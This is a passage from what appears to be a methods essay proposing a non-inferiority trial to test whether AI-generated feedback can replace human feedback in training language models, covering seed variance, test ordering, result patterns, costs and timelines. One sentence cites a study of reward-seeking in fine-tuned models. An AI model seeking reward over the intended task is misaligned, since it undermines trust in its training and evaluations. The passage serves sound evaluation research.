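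*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how this variation can distort a comparison of two rewards. It compares three policies trained to give accurate answers with three trained to give faithful reasons, measuring how strongly each policy's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. The average was 0.03 for the accuracy reward and 0.08 for the faithfulness reward. But the accuracy runs ranged from −0.07 to 0.11, so with one run of each, either reward could have scored higher.

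Standard errors on public leaderboards don't include variation between runs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), for example, reports standard errors of about 0.4 to 1.8 points for single policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, a common test of win rate. This suggests that measuring each run to within 1 point is realistic.

Investigators should therefore estimate σ in a pilot with at least five runs of the human-feedback arm, and then fix the number of runs for the trial. The EMA advises against adjusting the sample size during a non-inferiority trial without special statistical methods, even if nobody has seen which arm is ahead.

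### The order of tests

The investigators publish the following order before the final runs begin:

1. The human-feedback policies beat the SFT baseline, and the lower end of the interval for their gain is above the margin.
2. The degraded-feedback policies are significantly worse than the human-feedback ones.
3. AI feedback is non-inferior on the main outcome, the direct win rate.
4. AI feedback is non-inferior on every required safety outcome, each with its own margin.

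Each test has a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, and the investigators stop at the first failed test, which keeps the overall error rate at 2.5%. AI feedback needs no separate test against the baseline. If human feedback beats the baseline by more than the margin, and AI feedback falls short of human feedback by less than the margin, then AI feedback must also beat the baseline.

Measuring safety outcomes also requires several training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions, five times per setting. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. Rare harms also have to be tested with far more prompts.

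### Four patterns of results

Suppose the trial has ten runs per arm and AI feedback loses by 0.5 points in direct comparisons, with an interval from −1.3 to 2.3. The upper end is below the 3-point margin, but whether the trial supports the claim depends on the other results.

| Human feedback's gain over the baseline | Loss in the degraded arm | Safety | Claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (−1.5 to 3.5) | Not tested | Not tested | None |
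| 15 points (12.6 to 17.4) | 0.5 points (−1.3 to 2.3) | Not tested | None |
| 15 points (12.6 to 17.4) | 4 points (2.2 to 5.8) | One outcome not within its margin | Non-inferior on the main outcome only |
| 15 points (12.6 to 17.4) | 4 points (2.2 to 5.8) | All within their margins | Non-inferior on the main outcome and the safety outcomes tested |

In the top row, human feedback had no clear effect, so the trial could not show that AI feedback preserved one. A new trial would need better labellers or harder prompts.

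In the next row, human feedback clearly worked, but the degraded arm showed no clear loss, so the near-tie between human and AI feedback is not good evidence of non-inferiority.

The third pattern would justify using AI labels for ordinary helpfulness and keeping human labels for the kind of prompt on which safety was in doubt. If the safety interval is merely too wide to show non-inferiority, AI feedback may be just as safe, and a larger safety test could show whether it is.

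The last pattern supports the full claim, but only for this AI labeller, these human labellers and prompts, and a similar baseline.

The main test can also fail even if both checks succeed. If AI feedback loses by 2 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.8, it is measurably worse, but the trial doesn't show whether the loss exceeds the margin. Adding runs until the interval fits within the margin would raise the error rate, so the investigators would need to run a new trial or to have published a plan for extra runs at the start.

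### What it would cost and where to save

A trial with ten runs per arm requires training 30 policies, plus the pilot. It needs about 12,500 comparisons between AI and human feedback, the same number between degraded and human feedback, and perhaps 2,500 against the baseline. If each comparison takes ten minutes and evaluators earn $30 an hour, the 27,500 comparisons cost about $140,000. Labels cost about $37,000 if the trial uses one set of human labels. Safety tests and computing are extra. Paying people would probably be the largest expense for a small model, but the 30 training runs would be the largest at the scale of today's leading models.

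The cheapest useful version of the trial runs the whole protocol on a small model. Using DPO instead of reinforcement learning would use less compute and might require fewer runs, since *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. The trial's result would apply to larger models only if AI feedback has similar effects on them. A single pair of large policies could roughly check this.

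Investigators who compare many labellers or tasks can repeat one setting several times and use its variation as a guide to the variation in the others. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar check in their study of reward-seeking, repeating one fine-tune five times. The results varied little compared with the effects they reported elsewhere. They chose a setting that seemed especially variable, but they caution that they tested only one setting on one model, with an earlier version of their method.

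AI judges could also make most of the comparisons, while human evaluators check a random sample to estimate and subtract the judges' bias. This saves money if the judges usually agree with people. Otherwise, the correction is uncertain, and the trial needs nearly as many human comparisons as it would without AI judges.

Training each arm only once would save money but make the result unreliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single run for measuring quantities such as a model's speed, where repeated measurements can bound the error. It rejects a single run as evidence for a 2-point gain in accuracy, because most of the error comes from differences between seeds. Omitting the degraded arm would cut training by a third, but a tie between the other two arms could then simply mean that the evaluation was too insensitive to detect a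 difference. If money is short, it is better to test fewer outcomes and make a narrower claim.

### Whether models change too fast for a trial

A trial on a small model, including the pilot, could plausibly finish in two or three months. Developers may object that the AI labeller would be out of date by then because they replace their models every few months. Drug trials can take years because patients take years to get better or worse, but policies produce their answers immediately, and separate training runs can happen at the same time. At three minutes each, 50,000 labels would take 50 labellers just over a week, and the 27,500 comparisons would take 50 full-time evaluators between two and three weeks.

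If only the AI labeller changes, investigators can reuse the baseline, the human-feedback policies and the degraded policies in later trials. They need ten new runs, 12,500 new comparisons and the safety tests. Keeping the original human-feedback arm as the reference also prevents small losses from adding up over several changes of labeller. Medical researchers use a similar design, called a platform trial, in which they add new treatments to an existing trial and compare them with its shared control group.

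A new SFT baseline is a bigger problem because human feedback may improve it less. Investigators would have to retrain the human-feedback arm, and collect new labels if the old answers no longer resemble the new model's answers.

The objection is strongest for the largest models, because few developers would use the computing power needed for 30 runs to answer a question about labels. The coding experiments suggest that larger models may vary less between runs, which would reduce the number of runs needed. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a 3-point margin, the formula gives three runs per arm. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation, so investigators would need good evidence for it from earlier runs. A developer that can't do even three runs per arm could run the full trial on a smaller model from the same family and limit its claim to that model.
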